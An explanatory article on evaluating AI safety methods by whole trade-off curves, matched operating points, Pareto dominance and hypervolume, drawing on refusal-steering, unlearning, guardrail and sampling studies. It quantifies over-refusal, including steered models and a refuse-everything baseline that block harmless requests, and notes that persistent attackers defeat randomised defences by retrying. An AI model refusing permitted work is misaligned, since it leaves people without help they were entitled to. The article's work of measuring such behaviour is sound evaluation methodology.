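# Comparing AI safety methods by whole trade-off curves and at matched operating points

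## Safety metrics, guardrail metrics and operating points

AI safety methods are techniques for making an AI system less likely to cause harm. Those for language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, include filters that block dangerous requests, extra training in refusing them, adjustments to a model's internal activity while it writes, and procedures that remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Nearly all of them have drawbacks. A filter blocks some harmless requests along with the harmful ones, and removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology may also remove some of its knowledge of ordinary biology. Most methods also have a setting that makes them stricter or more lenient, and the tester chooses that setting, which makes it easy to compare two methods badly.

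Comparing safety methods requires at least two metrics. The *safety metric* measures what a method is meant to improve. For defences against misuse, it is usually the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful or adversarial requests that get a harmful answer. Researchers report a *guardrail metric* beside it to show how much the method worsens the system in other ways. A common choice is the *over-refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks. Lower values are better for both the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate.

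*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of how training shapes refusal, uses a typical set of measurements. It measures attack success on 2,000 adversarial prompts from one collection and 420 from another. It measures over-refusal on 250 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests worded to sound dangerous, and general ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects.

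### The refuse-everything solution

A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" has an attack success rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%. If attack success rate were the only metric, this program would tie with a perfect defence and beat every real defence that lets even one attack through.

Real methods can end up refusing everything. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while the model writes: h′ = h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is a direction associated with refusing, and α is the strength of the push. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered Google's Gemma-2-9B this way at four strengths. With a direction taken from safety refusals, the model at strength 10 refused 95% of harmful prompts and 25% of harmless ones. At 30 the figures were 97% and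 59%, at 60 they were 100% and 99%, and at 100 the model refused everything. Someone who looked only at the harmful prompts would have seen a five-point improvement from 10 to 60 and missed the 74-point rise in refusals of harmless prompts. The harmless figures are high because half of the harmless prompts in this test were ones the unsteered model already refused.

In *SafeSteer* (2026), a steered "teacher" model refuses nearly all of 805 harmless everyday instructions. This would make it unusable as a product, but it is used only to generate refusals for training a second model, which does not over-refuse.

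A low attack success rate does not show whether a model has learned to recognise harm or has just become reluctant to answer. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compares two forms of latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour and teaches the model to behave well regardless. The standard form trains on thousands of harmful prompts, while the paper's new form trains on 66 statements about personality. At comparable attack success rates, the model refused 99% of a set of harmless but toxic-sounding prompts after standard training and 66% after the new training. Without either form of training, it refused 53% of the same prompts, which are hard by design, so the standard form added 46 percentage points of over-refusal and the new form added 13.

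The guardrail metric must also be able to detect the damage. Merzouk and colleagues point out that ordinary capability benchmarks cannot distinguish a real drop in harmful answers from a general unwillingness to answer, so they also measured over-refusal. But over-refusal tests can miss other damage. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that as steering strength rises, refusals of unsafe requests first climb and then collapse to near zero, apparently because too strong a push disrupts the model's reasoning. A model in that state may write garbled text, which neither refuses a request nor helps an attacker. It could therefore score well on both attack success and over-refusal, but a test of general ability would detect the problem.

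### Dials and operating points

A *dial* is any control that moves a method along its trade-off between the safety metric and the guardrail metric. Each setting of the dial gives one value for each metric, and that pair of values is an *operating point*. The method's *trade-off curve* is the set of all operating points it reaches as the dial moves. A single operating point describes the method at only one setting, though people often read it as describing the method as a whole.

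A filter's operating point is usually set by a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the AI company Anthropic in which a classifier scores a model's output for harmfulness as it is produced and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also more innocent conversations. The tested system refused over 95% of held-out jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards), against 14% without the classifiers, and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype, which outside testers attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, put robustness first and refused a good deal more. The two versions differ in more than a threshold, but quoting the prototype's robustness beside the later version's refusal rate would still wrongly present results from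 two systems as one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor system, begins its first comparison by setting the thresholds of both designs to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The final design refused 0.05% of production traffic.

Steering is adjusted through its strength, α. Joad and colleagues tried eleven refusal directions, each drawn from a different kind of refusal, and found nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal for all of them. Changing the direction mainly altered how the model phrased its refusals. Some methods have two adjustable settings. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) steer a model only when a detector's harm score for the prompt exceeds a threshold, so they must choose both the threshold and the steering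 strength. They kept the strength below the level at which the text degenerates. They also found that their defence did no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires, which suggests that this design's performance comes mostly from the detector.

Unlearning, the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model, looks different because the metrics are different. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tried to make small language models forget biology and keep the rest of Wikipedia. One of the methods they used trains the model to minimise

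L = L(retain) − λ · L(forget),

where each L on the right is the model's prediction error on one body of text (with the error on the forget text reweighted) and λ is a positive number. Minimising the whole pushes the error down on what the model should keep and up on what it should forget. A larger λ puts more weight on forgetting. The safety metric here is the rise in error on biology, for which higher is better up to a point, and the guardrail metric is the rise in error on everything else. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) writes the same kind of dial as a weight w, with (1 − w) on forgetting and w on retaining, and sweeps it from 0.1 to 0.9.

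Wybitul and colleagues tested whether biology is easier to unlearn from models that store it separately. They ran each unlearning method at four to six settings and then read off the damage at one fixed amount of forgetting. With two of the three methods, the models with the best-separated knowledge had about a quarter as much damage as the most entangled model. This is a *matched comparison*, which sets the candidates to an equal value on one metric and compares them on the other. The matched metric can be safety, as it is here, or side effects, as with the two filters at 0.1%.

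The length of safety training is often an adjustable setting, though it is rarely treated as one. Merzouk and colleagues saved their models at successive stages of training and plotted each saved version's attack success against its score on a short form of MMLU. They then compared training variants at the stage where each had brought attack success down to 5%. Several of the rival variants could also reach a low attack success rate, but they had lost much more general ability by then.

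### Dominance between points

One operating point *dominates* another if it is no worse on every metric and better on at least one. If each point is written as (r, a), where r is over-refusal and a is attack success, then (r₁, a₁) dominates (r₂, a₂) when r₁ ≤ r₂, a₁ ≤ a₂ and at least one inequality is strict. For a metric on which higher is better, such as exam accuracy, the inequality is reversed. For any two points, either one dominates the other, they are equal on both metrics, or each is better on one metric, in which case they are *incomparable*.

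In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both kinds of failure in 21 openly available models. Five of their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, include examples of every case except a tie. Their "harmful compliance rate", the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe answer, serves here as the measure of attack success.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
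|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen dominates Llama and Airavata because its rates are lower in both columns. It is incomparable with Falcon, which never gave an unsafe answer but refused nearly twelve times as many harmless prompts. It is also incomparable with DeepSeek, although few people would hesitate to choose Qwen, since its over-refusal rate is only about half a point higher and its harmful compliance rate is almost 30 points lower. Dominance ignores the size of differences, so a tiny difference can determine whether one model dominates another. Qwen's harmful compliance rate is 0.14 points lower than Llama's according to a single AI judge, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that judges disagree substantially about harmful compliance but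 agree closely about over-refusal.

Across all 21 models the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). On this evidence, models that refuse more harmless requests do not tend to resist more attacks, and Airavata does badly on both. The trade-off appears when someone adjusts the setting of one method on one model, but it need not appear when comparing models from different developers.

People use the word "dominates" loosely, so claims of dominance are worth checking against the numbers. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) proposed a form of safety training that updates only a quarter of a model's attention heads (the components that move information between words), choosing those where safety and general ability conflict least. They claim in a caption that the method dominates the frontier on all three models they tested. Compared with the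 obvious control, updating a randomly chosen quarter of the heads, it does so only on Qwen. There their method scored 73.29 for general ability and 81.50 for safety, against 70.47 and 78.56 for the random choice, where higher is better for both. On Llama it scored 61.34 and 92.62 against 57.81 and 94.43, so it kept more ability but gave up some safety. The pattern on Mistral was the same as on Llama. The method may still be better on those two models, but these scores can't establish that, because neither choice scored higher on both measures.

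Unlearning methods often produce incomparable results, where each method is better on a different metric. In tests on one Llama model, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that PALU scored 93.0% on the paper's measure of forgetting but halved performance on a general reasoning benchmark. RMU preserved 99.2% of the model's usefulness but failed to remove the knowledge. Neither result seems desirable, because each method does so poorly on one of the two goals.

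The *Pareto front* is the set of points that no other point under consideration dominates. In the table above, these are Qwen, Falcon and DeepSeek. Being on the front is a weak distinction, because a model that refuses everything is also on it unless another model reaches zero attack success while answering at least some harmless requests. A model with no defence is on it too if every defence causes some over-refusal. Excluding the refuse-everything model requires a *budget*, which is the worst guardrail value that a comparison or deployment allows. A budget of 5% over-refusal excludes both that model and Falcon.

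### Three invented filters

Suppose three filters protect the same model and each is tested on the same prompts at five thresholds. Each entry is an invented attack success rate, in per cent.

| Over-refusal rate | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no defence) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 1% | 60 | 50 | 35 |
| 3% | 42 | 33 | 30 |
| 5% | 30 | 22 | 28 |
| 10% | 18 | 12 | 25 |
| 20% | 10 | 7 | 23 |
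| 100% (refusing everything) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three filters do much better than chance. A filter that refused a random 20% of all requests would have an over-refusal rate of 20% and an attack success rate of 56%, four fifths of the original 70%. Filter C has the lowest attack success rate at over-refusal rates of 1% and 3% and the highest at 10% and 20%, so its curve crosses the other two.

At each of the five thresholds, filter B has a lower attack success rate than filter A for the same over-refusal rate. The gap is ten percentage points at the strictest over-refusal budget and three at the loosest. Every tested point of filter A therefore has a point of filter B that dominates it.

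Now suppose that a paper reports one operating point for each. It runs A at 20% over-refusal, perhaps because A's developers shipped it that way, and B at 3%, perhaps because B came out of a consumer product where refusals annoy customers. Attack success is 10% for A and 33% for B. The paper declares A the winner by 23 points. Nobody has falsified anything, and the better filter has lost. (Rescaling a metric can produce a false winner as well.)

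Reporting the over-refusal rates would help a little. Readers would see that one filter has 20% over-refusal and 10% attack success, while the other has 3% and 33%. Neither is better on both metrics, so a careful reader still could not tell which filter was better. Filter B's own attack success rises from 7% to 33% when its over-refusal rate falls from 20% to 3%, a difference of 26 points. The 23-point gap between the two filters could therefore come entirely from their different operating points.

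Plotting both curves would expose the mistake, because B's curve lies below A's from 1% to 20% over-refusal. A matched comparison would expose it with less testing, since it needs only one more test of one filter. If A is moved to 3% over-refusal, its attack success is 42%, compared with 33% for B. If B is instead moved to 20%, its attack success is 7%, compared with 10% for A.

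## Tracing a trade-off curve by moving a dial

Each of the three invented filters had results at five thresholds. To produce results like these, a tester runs a *sweep*, moving the method's dial through a series of settings and measuring both metrics at each one.

### The steps of a sweep

The tester first chooses which of the method's settings to use as the dial. (A setting that improves both metrics can be fixed at its best value instead of swept.) Everything else stays fixed: the model, the test prompts, the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful, and the method's other settings. Next the tester picks the dial values to try, which should range from off to too strict for anyone to use. The tester measures both metrics at each value, drops the dominated points and plots the rest with one metric on each axis.

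A threshold is the easiest example of a dial. Suppose a filter gives every prompt a harm score between 0 and 1, and the model answers every prompt that gets past the filter. Five harmful prompts score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.30, and five harmless ones score 0.80, 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. Only thresholds equal to one of these scores need testing, because moving the threshold between two neighbouring scores doesn't change which prompts get past the filter.

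| Filter blocks scores of at least | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts answered | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | yes |
| 0.90 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | no |
| 0.80 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | yes |
| 0.70 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | no |
| 0.40 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | yes |
| 0.30 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | no |
| 0.20 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | yes |
| 0.10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | yes |

Three of the eight settings remain after removing those that have no advantage over another setting. For example, the 0.80 threshold is removed because it flags one more harmless prompt than the 0.90 threshold and no more harmful ones.

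Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give a procedure that finds all these points in one pass. It sorts the prompts from the highest score to the lowest, keeps a running count of harmful and harmless prompts, and records a point whenever the score changes. Waiting for the score to change matters when prompts tie. Three prompts here score 0.70, two of them harmful. If a program recorded a point after every prompt and reached the two harmful ones first, it would record one harmless prompt blocked and one harmful prompt answered, which is better than any threshold can do. If it reached the harmless prompt first, it would record a point worse than any real one nearby. Ties are common when a filter gives coarse scores, such as whole numbers from 1 to 10.

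### Two earlier fields that needed sweeps

Plotting hits against false alarms as a threshold moves is an old technique from signal detection that doctors have long used to assess diagnostic tests. In machine learning, the argument for varying settings other than a threshold came from two fields where papers kept reporting improvements that nobody could compare.

One was text generation, where several groups in the 2010s trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network writes text and another tries to tell it from human writing. Their papers reported better sentences than ordinary language models produced, which learn by predicting the next word. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that most of these papers measured only quality. A model that repeats one good sentence gets a perfect score on the quality metric the field was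 using.

An ordinary language model can also trade variety for quality, by lowering its sampling temperature. The model gives each candidate next word a score z and picks word i with probability

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all candidate words and T is the temperature. A low T concentrates the probability on the likeliest words. On a synthetic test of quality where lower scores are better, four published GANs had scored between 6.91 and 8.74. The ordinary model scored 9.40 at temperature 1 and looked like the worst of the lot. At temperature 0.4 it scored 5.50 and at 0.001 it scored 4.58, which beats every GAN, although at that temperature it produces a single sequence again and again.

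Caccia and colleagues therefore swept the temperature of each model and plotted quality against diversity. The ordinary models did better than the GANs over the whole range, on both the synthetic test and news text. At temperature 0.8, for example, the ordinary model beat LeakGAN on both measures on news text, scoring 0.32 against 0.27 for quality, where higher is better, and 0.41 against 0.51 for repetitiveness, where lower is better. The result is more convincing because the team's own GAN had six times as many tuning trials as the ordinary model. On news text, they stopped lowering the temperature once the output had become so repetitive that a second model trained on it learned little more than word frequencies.

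Other researchers quickly adopted the temperature sweep. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) used it to test a GAN that had no ordinary language-model training. The GAN performed about as well as an ordinary language model overall, scoring slightly better on a metric that compares the meanings of generated and real sentences and worse on a metric of diversity. The sweep removed the problem of arbitrary operating points, but the result still depended on which metrics the testers plotted.

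Not everyone adopted this habit. In 2024 a paper introduced min-p, a rule that discards candidate words whose probability is too small a fraction of the most likely word's, and claimed gains in both quality and diversity. It was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence. In the original paper's second study with human raters, min-p beat the other rules only at dominated points, which nobody would choose to use because min-p had both higher quality and higher diversity at some other tested setting.

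Schaeffer and colleagues also ran their own sweep on a set of school maths problems, using 31 temperatures, six values of each rule's own parameter and three random seeds. They compared the rules' best scores over equal numbers of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others, though with one prompt format it scored higher on 2 of 12 models. The number of settings must be equal for a fair comparison because the best of a hundred settings will usually beat the best of ten, even if the methods are equally good. In one of the original paper's tests, min-p had about twice as many settings as its closest rival and about ten times as many as plain temperature sampling.

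The other field was neural network pruning, which removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller or faster, usually with some loss of accuracy. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected 81 papers to find out which methods worked best, but could not tell. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, in 195 combinations. More than a quarter did not compare their method with any other pruning method. Most described a method's trade-off on a given network with a single operating point, and few used more than three. Blalock and colleagues recommended at least five operating points, and suggested shrinking the network by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

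They also pruned more than 800 networks themselves and found that a comparison can mislead when everything else isn't kept fixed. They trained two copies of one network design with different learning rates, then pruned each copy with two methods. One method never beat the other when both started from the same copy, but it appeared to win when they started from different copies, even when the comparison used the change in accuracy instead of the accuracy itself. The equivalent mistake for safety methods is to test each one on a different chatbot and then compare how much each reduced attack success.

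The pruning recommendations had less effect. Three years later, Wang, Qin and colleagues still found the field's benchmarks in disarray in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023), and their own table of published methods gives only one pair of accuracy and speed-up for most of them. They took a simple method from 2017 and retrained the pruned network with a better learning-rate schedule. It reached 75.24% accuracy at a 2.31-fold speed-up, which beat a 2020 method on both measures (74.98% at 1.78-fold). Some of the apparent progress had therefore come from better retraining. Wang and colleagues propose using the same starting network and retraining for every method, so that any claimed advantage comes from the pruning itself.

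Under this rule, the shared setting may suit one method and handicap another. Giving each method an equal number of tries, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, avoids this problem but requires more runs.

### What each kind of dial costs

A threshold is the dial that takes the least computation to test. The tester runs the model once on every prompt, saves the answers and the filter's scores, and can then compute the result at any threshold without running anything again. With 500 prompts, the tester needs only 500 answers, whether for ten thresholds or a thousand. This works only while the prompts stay the same. Attackers who adapt to a filter will write different prompts for a strict threshold than for a lenient one, so a test with live attackers has to be rerun at each setting.

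Sampling temperature and steering strength change what the model writes, so testing ten settings on 500 prompts requires 5,000 answers, and a judge has to grade them all. Each setting still takes fairly little compute because it needs no training, but the total can grow. The sweep by Schaeffer and colleagues required 1,767 test runs for every version of every model. Including a repeat in a second prompt format, it took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 data-centre chips, equivalent to 250 days on a single chip.

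Dials that act during training take the most compute to test, such as the weight on forgetting in an unlearning loss, the weight on harmlessness in a reward, and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests in the training data. Each setting needs its own training run before testing, and preferably several, because two runs with the same settings can produce models that behave differently. The compute required helps explain why Wybitul and colleagues used so few settings per method in their unlearning study.

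Training length is an exception, since one run passes through every shorter length. Saving the model at intervals, as Merzouk and colleagues did, gives many operating points from one run. These saved models may perform slightly worse than a full run of the same length would, because training schedules often shrink the learning rate towards the end and a model saved halfway has missed that stage.

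### Settings that bunch up or leave gaps

Evenly spaced settings rarely give evenly spaced points on the curve. Of the four steering strengths that Joad and colleagues tested, the top two gave almost the same refusal rate on harmless prompts, and none brought that rate low enough for most deployments. The tester can fix the spacing by starting with a few widely spaced settings, then adding one between the neighbouring points that are furthest apart. With saved filter scores, the tester can instead calculate the setting that gives a chosen result. To block 1% of harmless prompts, for example, the tester sets the threshold at the score that the top 1% of them reach.

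Some dials only move in jumps. Caccia and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences while the model writes, as an alternative to temperature. Going from one candidate to two, or from two to three, changed the results so much that most of the curve had no points. They also tried generating many sentences and keeping only those to which the model assigned a high enough probability. That dial moves smoothly, but generation became exponentially slower as they raised the probability threshold. Both alternatives gave a slightly better trade-off than temperature where they could be used, but temperature remained the better dial for comparing models because it moves smoothly and takes little compute.

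*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) gives a safety example in which the settings both bunch up and leave a gap. Sigdel and Baral built a permission layer that sits between an automated program, such as an AI agent, and the tools it calls, such as a file system or a command line. The layer has five levels of strictness. P0 enforces nothing, P1 checks that each call has the right form, and P2 adds lists of allowed and forbidden tools. P3 adds limits on what a call may contain and on how many calls a program may make. P4 adds human approval for risky calls and hides secrets in the output. They replayed recorded sequences of tool calls, without a language model, and inserted unsafe calls and tool failures.

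| Level | Unsafe calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0, P1 and P2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.356 |
| P3 | 0.597 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| P4 | 0.681 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

The five levels give three distinct outcomes. P1 and P2 blocked none of the inserted unsafe calls, so on these metrics they are the same as having no policy. P3 blocked about 60% of them and cut task success by more than half. These results don't show whether a policy could block 30% of unsafe calls with little loss of task success. The jump probably occurs because P3 switches on several kinds of rule together. Adding the rules one at a time might produce intermediate points, and so might varying one of the numerical limits inside P3, such as the number of calls allowed per minute.

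The evidence for a difference between P3 and P4 is also weak. The study had 225 runs, or 45 per level, so the three success rates correspond to 16, 6 and 3 successful runs. Sigdel and Baral report no significant difference between P3 and P4 in either task success or unsafe calls blocked.

Whether P3 is dropped as a dominated point depends on the guardrail metric. If the metric is task success, neither point dominates the other, because P3 has higher task success than P4. But both block the same share of harmless calls, so if that share is the metric, P4 dominates P3. One reason to prefer the second metric is that Sigdel and Baral count a task as successful only if it finishes without violating the policy, so a stricter policy can lower the success rate partly by definition. If testers also publish the dropped points, readers can redo the comparison with a different metric.

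### Grids and automatic search

Many guardrails have several settings that interact, so sweeping only one can miss the best combinations. The simplest solution is a grid, which tests every combination. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Four safety instructions could each be on or off, and a filter could be off or use one of two thresholds, giving 2⁴ × 3 = 48 combinations. Abdulkadir tested each combination on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts.

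Each additional on-off setting doubles the size of a grid. Abdulkadir then used Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to choose what to try next, to search the same 48 combinations. It ran 24 trials with only ten prompts of each kind, and he retested the best five combinations in full. The search found settings about as good as the grid's best, and Abdulkadir says it took about an eighth of the running time. The grid search required 7,200 generated answers and the Optuna search 1,470, including the retests, so the reduction in answers was closer to fivefold.

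The study is better evidence for the saving than for any particular guardrail. The thresholds have misleading names, because the "strict" filter blocks an answer at a harm score of 0.8 and the "mild" one at 0.5, so the mild filter should block more. Without any safety instructions, however, the malware success rate was 44% with the mild filter and 38% with the strict one. This could not have happened if a reliable judge had scored the same answers for both filters. But Abdulkadir generated new answers for each combination, and the difference is only three prompts out of 50. Applying both thresholds to one saved set of answers would have removed this noise and avoided generating a third of the grid's answers.

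The same classifier also filtered the answers and judged them, as Abdulkadir acknowledges. The mild filter had already replaced every answer the classifier scored at 0.5 or above with a fixed refusal, yet 90% of jailbreak prompts still counted as successful. The classifier was probably reacting to the alarming prompt even when the reply was a refusal. The grid also has no measure of over-refusal. For harmless prompts, it reports the share of answers the classifier flagged as harmful, and a model can refuse a harmless request without being flagged.

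### Reaching points between two settings

Plots usually join neighbouring operating points with straight lines. For the invented filter B, attack success is 33% at 3% over-refusal and 22% at 5%, so the line between them passes through 27.5% at 4%. Nobody has tested a threshold that gives those values, but there is a way to reach them. For each request, the system tosses a fair coin and uses the 3% threshold on heads and the 5% threshold on tails. If it uses setting 1 with probability w and setting 2 otherwise, the expected rates are

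r = w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂ and a = w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₂,

where r is over-refusal and a is attack success. Provost and Fawcett prove that a weighted coin can reach any point on the line in this way.

The coin must ignore the content of the request, and both settings must be available while the system runs. Keeping both available is easy for a threshold, but a dial that acts during training requires keeping two models in service. (Merging their weights into one model is a different operation and has its own curve.) The metrics must also be rates with a fixed denominator, such as the total number of harmless prompts. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* that precision, the share of blocked requests that really were harmful, does not follow a straight line. Suppose a lenient setting blocks 10 requests, all harmful, for a precision of 100%,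 and a strict one blocks 90, of which 45 are harmful, for a precision of 50%. An even mix blocks 50 requests on average, of which 27.5 are harmful, so its precision is about 55% rather than the midpoint of 75%.

A mix can even beat a setting that no single tested setting dominates. Filter C has 25% attack success at 10% over-refusal and 23% at 20%. If the system refuses one request in nine at random and uses the 10% threshold for the rest, over-refusal is 20% and attack success is 22.2%, slightly better than filter C's 23%. Pic and colleagues note that the best curve random mixing can reach is the outer boundary formed by stretching straight lines around all the points. For the same geometric reason, a search that minimises a weighted sum of the metrics, as Abdulkadir's did, would never choose filter C's 20% setting, whatever the weights.

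All of this assumes that each attacker tries once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) calculates what happens when an attacker repeats the same input against a defence that makes a fresh random choice each time. If the defence is right with probability p on one try, it is right on all N tries with probability p^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows unless p is 1.

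In the coin toss between filter B's two thresholds, 22% of attacks succeed under both and a further 11% succeed only under the lenient one. An attacker with one of those further attacks needs the coin to land on heads once. After N tries, overall attack success is

22 + 11·(1 − 0.5^N) per cent,

which is 27.5% for one try and 32.7% for five. By then the mix is hardly safer than the lenient threshold alone, and it still refuses more harmless requests. The trick with filter C fails even sooner. After two tries its attack success is 24.7%, worse than the 23% from simply setting the threshold at 20% over-refusal. When attackers can retry, straight lines on the plot are therefore too optimistic. It is safer to draw steps, so that a budget of 4% over-refusal gets the 33% attack success of the 3% setting until someone tests a threshold in between.

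*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats attack and defence as a game and proves that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. The paper's randomised image classifier kept 55% accuracy under a strong attack, against 42% for a standard defence. However, the 55% is an average over the classifier's random choices, and an attacker with unlimited tries needs only one of those choices to fail.

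A system can keep the average rates of a mix without giving attackers a new coin toss each time they resend a request. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) studies how closely a fixed rule can imitate a random one. One way is to replace the coin toss with a hash function, which turns the text of the request into a number that looks random. The same request then always meets the same threshold, but with an ordinary hash, changing one character is enough to get a new number. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) uses a locality-sensitive hash, which tends to give similar inputs the same number. Small edits then seldom help, though an attacker who rewrites the whole request may still get a different number.

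## Dominance between curves, hypervolume and other summary numbers

A sweep gives each method a set of operating points, so comparing two methods means comparing two sets. The tools for this come from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with conflicting goals. *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2002) defines ways to compare search programs that each return a set of trade-offs instead of one answer, and its definitions apply unchanged to safety methods.

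### Dominance between sets

Zitzler and colleagues first remove from each set any point that another point in the same set dominates. They then define five relations between the reduced sets, here called S and T.

| Relation | Condition |
|---|---|
| S strictly dominates T | For every point of T, S has a point that is better on every metric |
| S dominates T | For every point of T, S has a point that dominates it |
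| S is better than T | For every point of T, S has a point that equals or dominates it, and the two sets differ |
| S weakly dominates T | For every point of T, S has a point that equals or dominates it |
| S and T are incomparable | Neither set weakly dominates the other |

Strict dominance implies dominance, dominance implies "better", and "better" implies weak dominance. Every set weakly dominates itself, so weak dominance alone is no reason to prefer one method over another. Of these four relations, "better" is the least demanding one that does give a reason.

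At the five thresholds of the invented filters, B dominates A, but not strictly. For example, A has 60% attack success at 1% over-refusal, and no setting of B beats both numbers. If all of B's over-refusal rates were half a percentage point lower, B would strictly dominate A. If the sets also include the undefended model and the refuse-everything model, which all three filters share, B is only "better" than A, because the two filters tie at those points.

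Filters B and C are incomparable. None of B's settings equals or dominates C's setting at 1% over-refusal, where attack success is 35%, and none of C's settings gets near the 12% attack success that B reaches at 10% over-refusal.

*Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2023) defines set dominance through regions, which is easier to see on a plot. With over-refusal on the horizontal axis and attack success on the vertical one, each point dominates the region above it and to its right. A set S weakly dominates a set T when the region that S dominates contains the region that T dominates.

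These relations compare only tested settings, so uneven testing can change them. Suppose someone adds a sixth threshold for filter A and measures 11% attack success at 19% over-refusal. Filter B has 12% attack success at 10% over-refusal and 7% at 20%, so none of its tested settings equals or dominates the new one. The sets are now incomparable, although B would probably have beaten A at 19% over-refusal if tested there. Testing both methods at the same over-refusal rates avoids the problem.

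### Hypervolume as a staircase

"Incomparable" is an unhelpful answer for someone who has to rank ten methods. *Hypervolume* always gives a ranking, because it reduces each set to one number, the size of the region that the set dominates. The region stretches outwards without limit, so whoever computes it must choose a *reference point*, a bad corner of the plot where the measuring stops. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define the hypervolume of a set S with reference point z as

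H(S) = Λ({q : p ≤ q ≤ z for some p in S}).

Lower values are better on every metric here, and the inequalities must hold for each metric separately. Λ is area for two metrics and volume for three. A larger hypervolume is better.

With two metrics the region has the shape of a staircase. Drop the points that lie beyond the reference point (r\*, a\*) and sort the rest by over-refusal rate, from r₁ up to rₙ. Each point contributes a rectangle that reaches from its own over-refusal rate to the next one:

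H = Σ (rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ) · (a\* − aᵢ), with rₙ₊₁ = r\*.

The reference point for the three filters is 25% over-refusal and 60% attack success. The undefended model (70% attack success) and the refuse-everything model (100% over-refusal) both fall outside the region it bounds. Each entry below is a width times a height.

| Over-refusal range | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 2 × 25 = 50 |
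| 3% to 5% | 2 × 18 = 36 | 2 × 27 = 54 | 2 × 30 = 60 |
| 5% to 10% | 5 × 30 = 150 | 5 × 38 = 190 | 5 × 32 = 160 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 × 42 = 420 | 10 × 48 = 480 | 10 × 35 = 350 |
| 20% to 25% | 5 × 50 = 250 | 5 × 53 = 265 | 5 × 37 = 185 |
| Hypervolume | 856 | 1009 | 805 |

Filter B comes first, A second and C last. The totals are in square percentage points, which are hard to interpret, but dividing them by 25 turns them into averages. The height of the staircase at any over-refusal budget is how far the filter's best setting within that budget brings attack success below 60%. Over all budgets from 0% to 25%, the average height is 40.4 percentage points for B, 34.2 for A and 32.2 for C.

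A third metric, such as general ability, turns the area into a volume. Guerreiro and colleagues describe how to compute it by sorting the points on one metric, cutting the volume into slabs, and adding up each slab's base area times its thickness. The exact calculation is quick for two or three metrics but becomes infeasible as the number grows. Few safety comparisons have enough metrics for that to matter.

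### Choosing a reference point

If the reference point moves to 10% over-refusal, with attack success still at 60%, only the first three rows of the table remain. Filter C now scores 270, B 264 and A 186. The filters haven't changed, but the new reference point excludes the range where B is furthest ahead.

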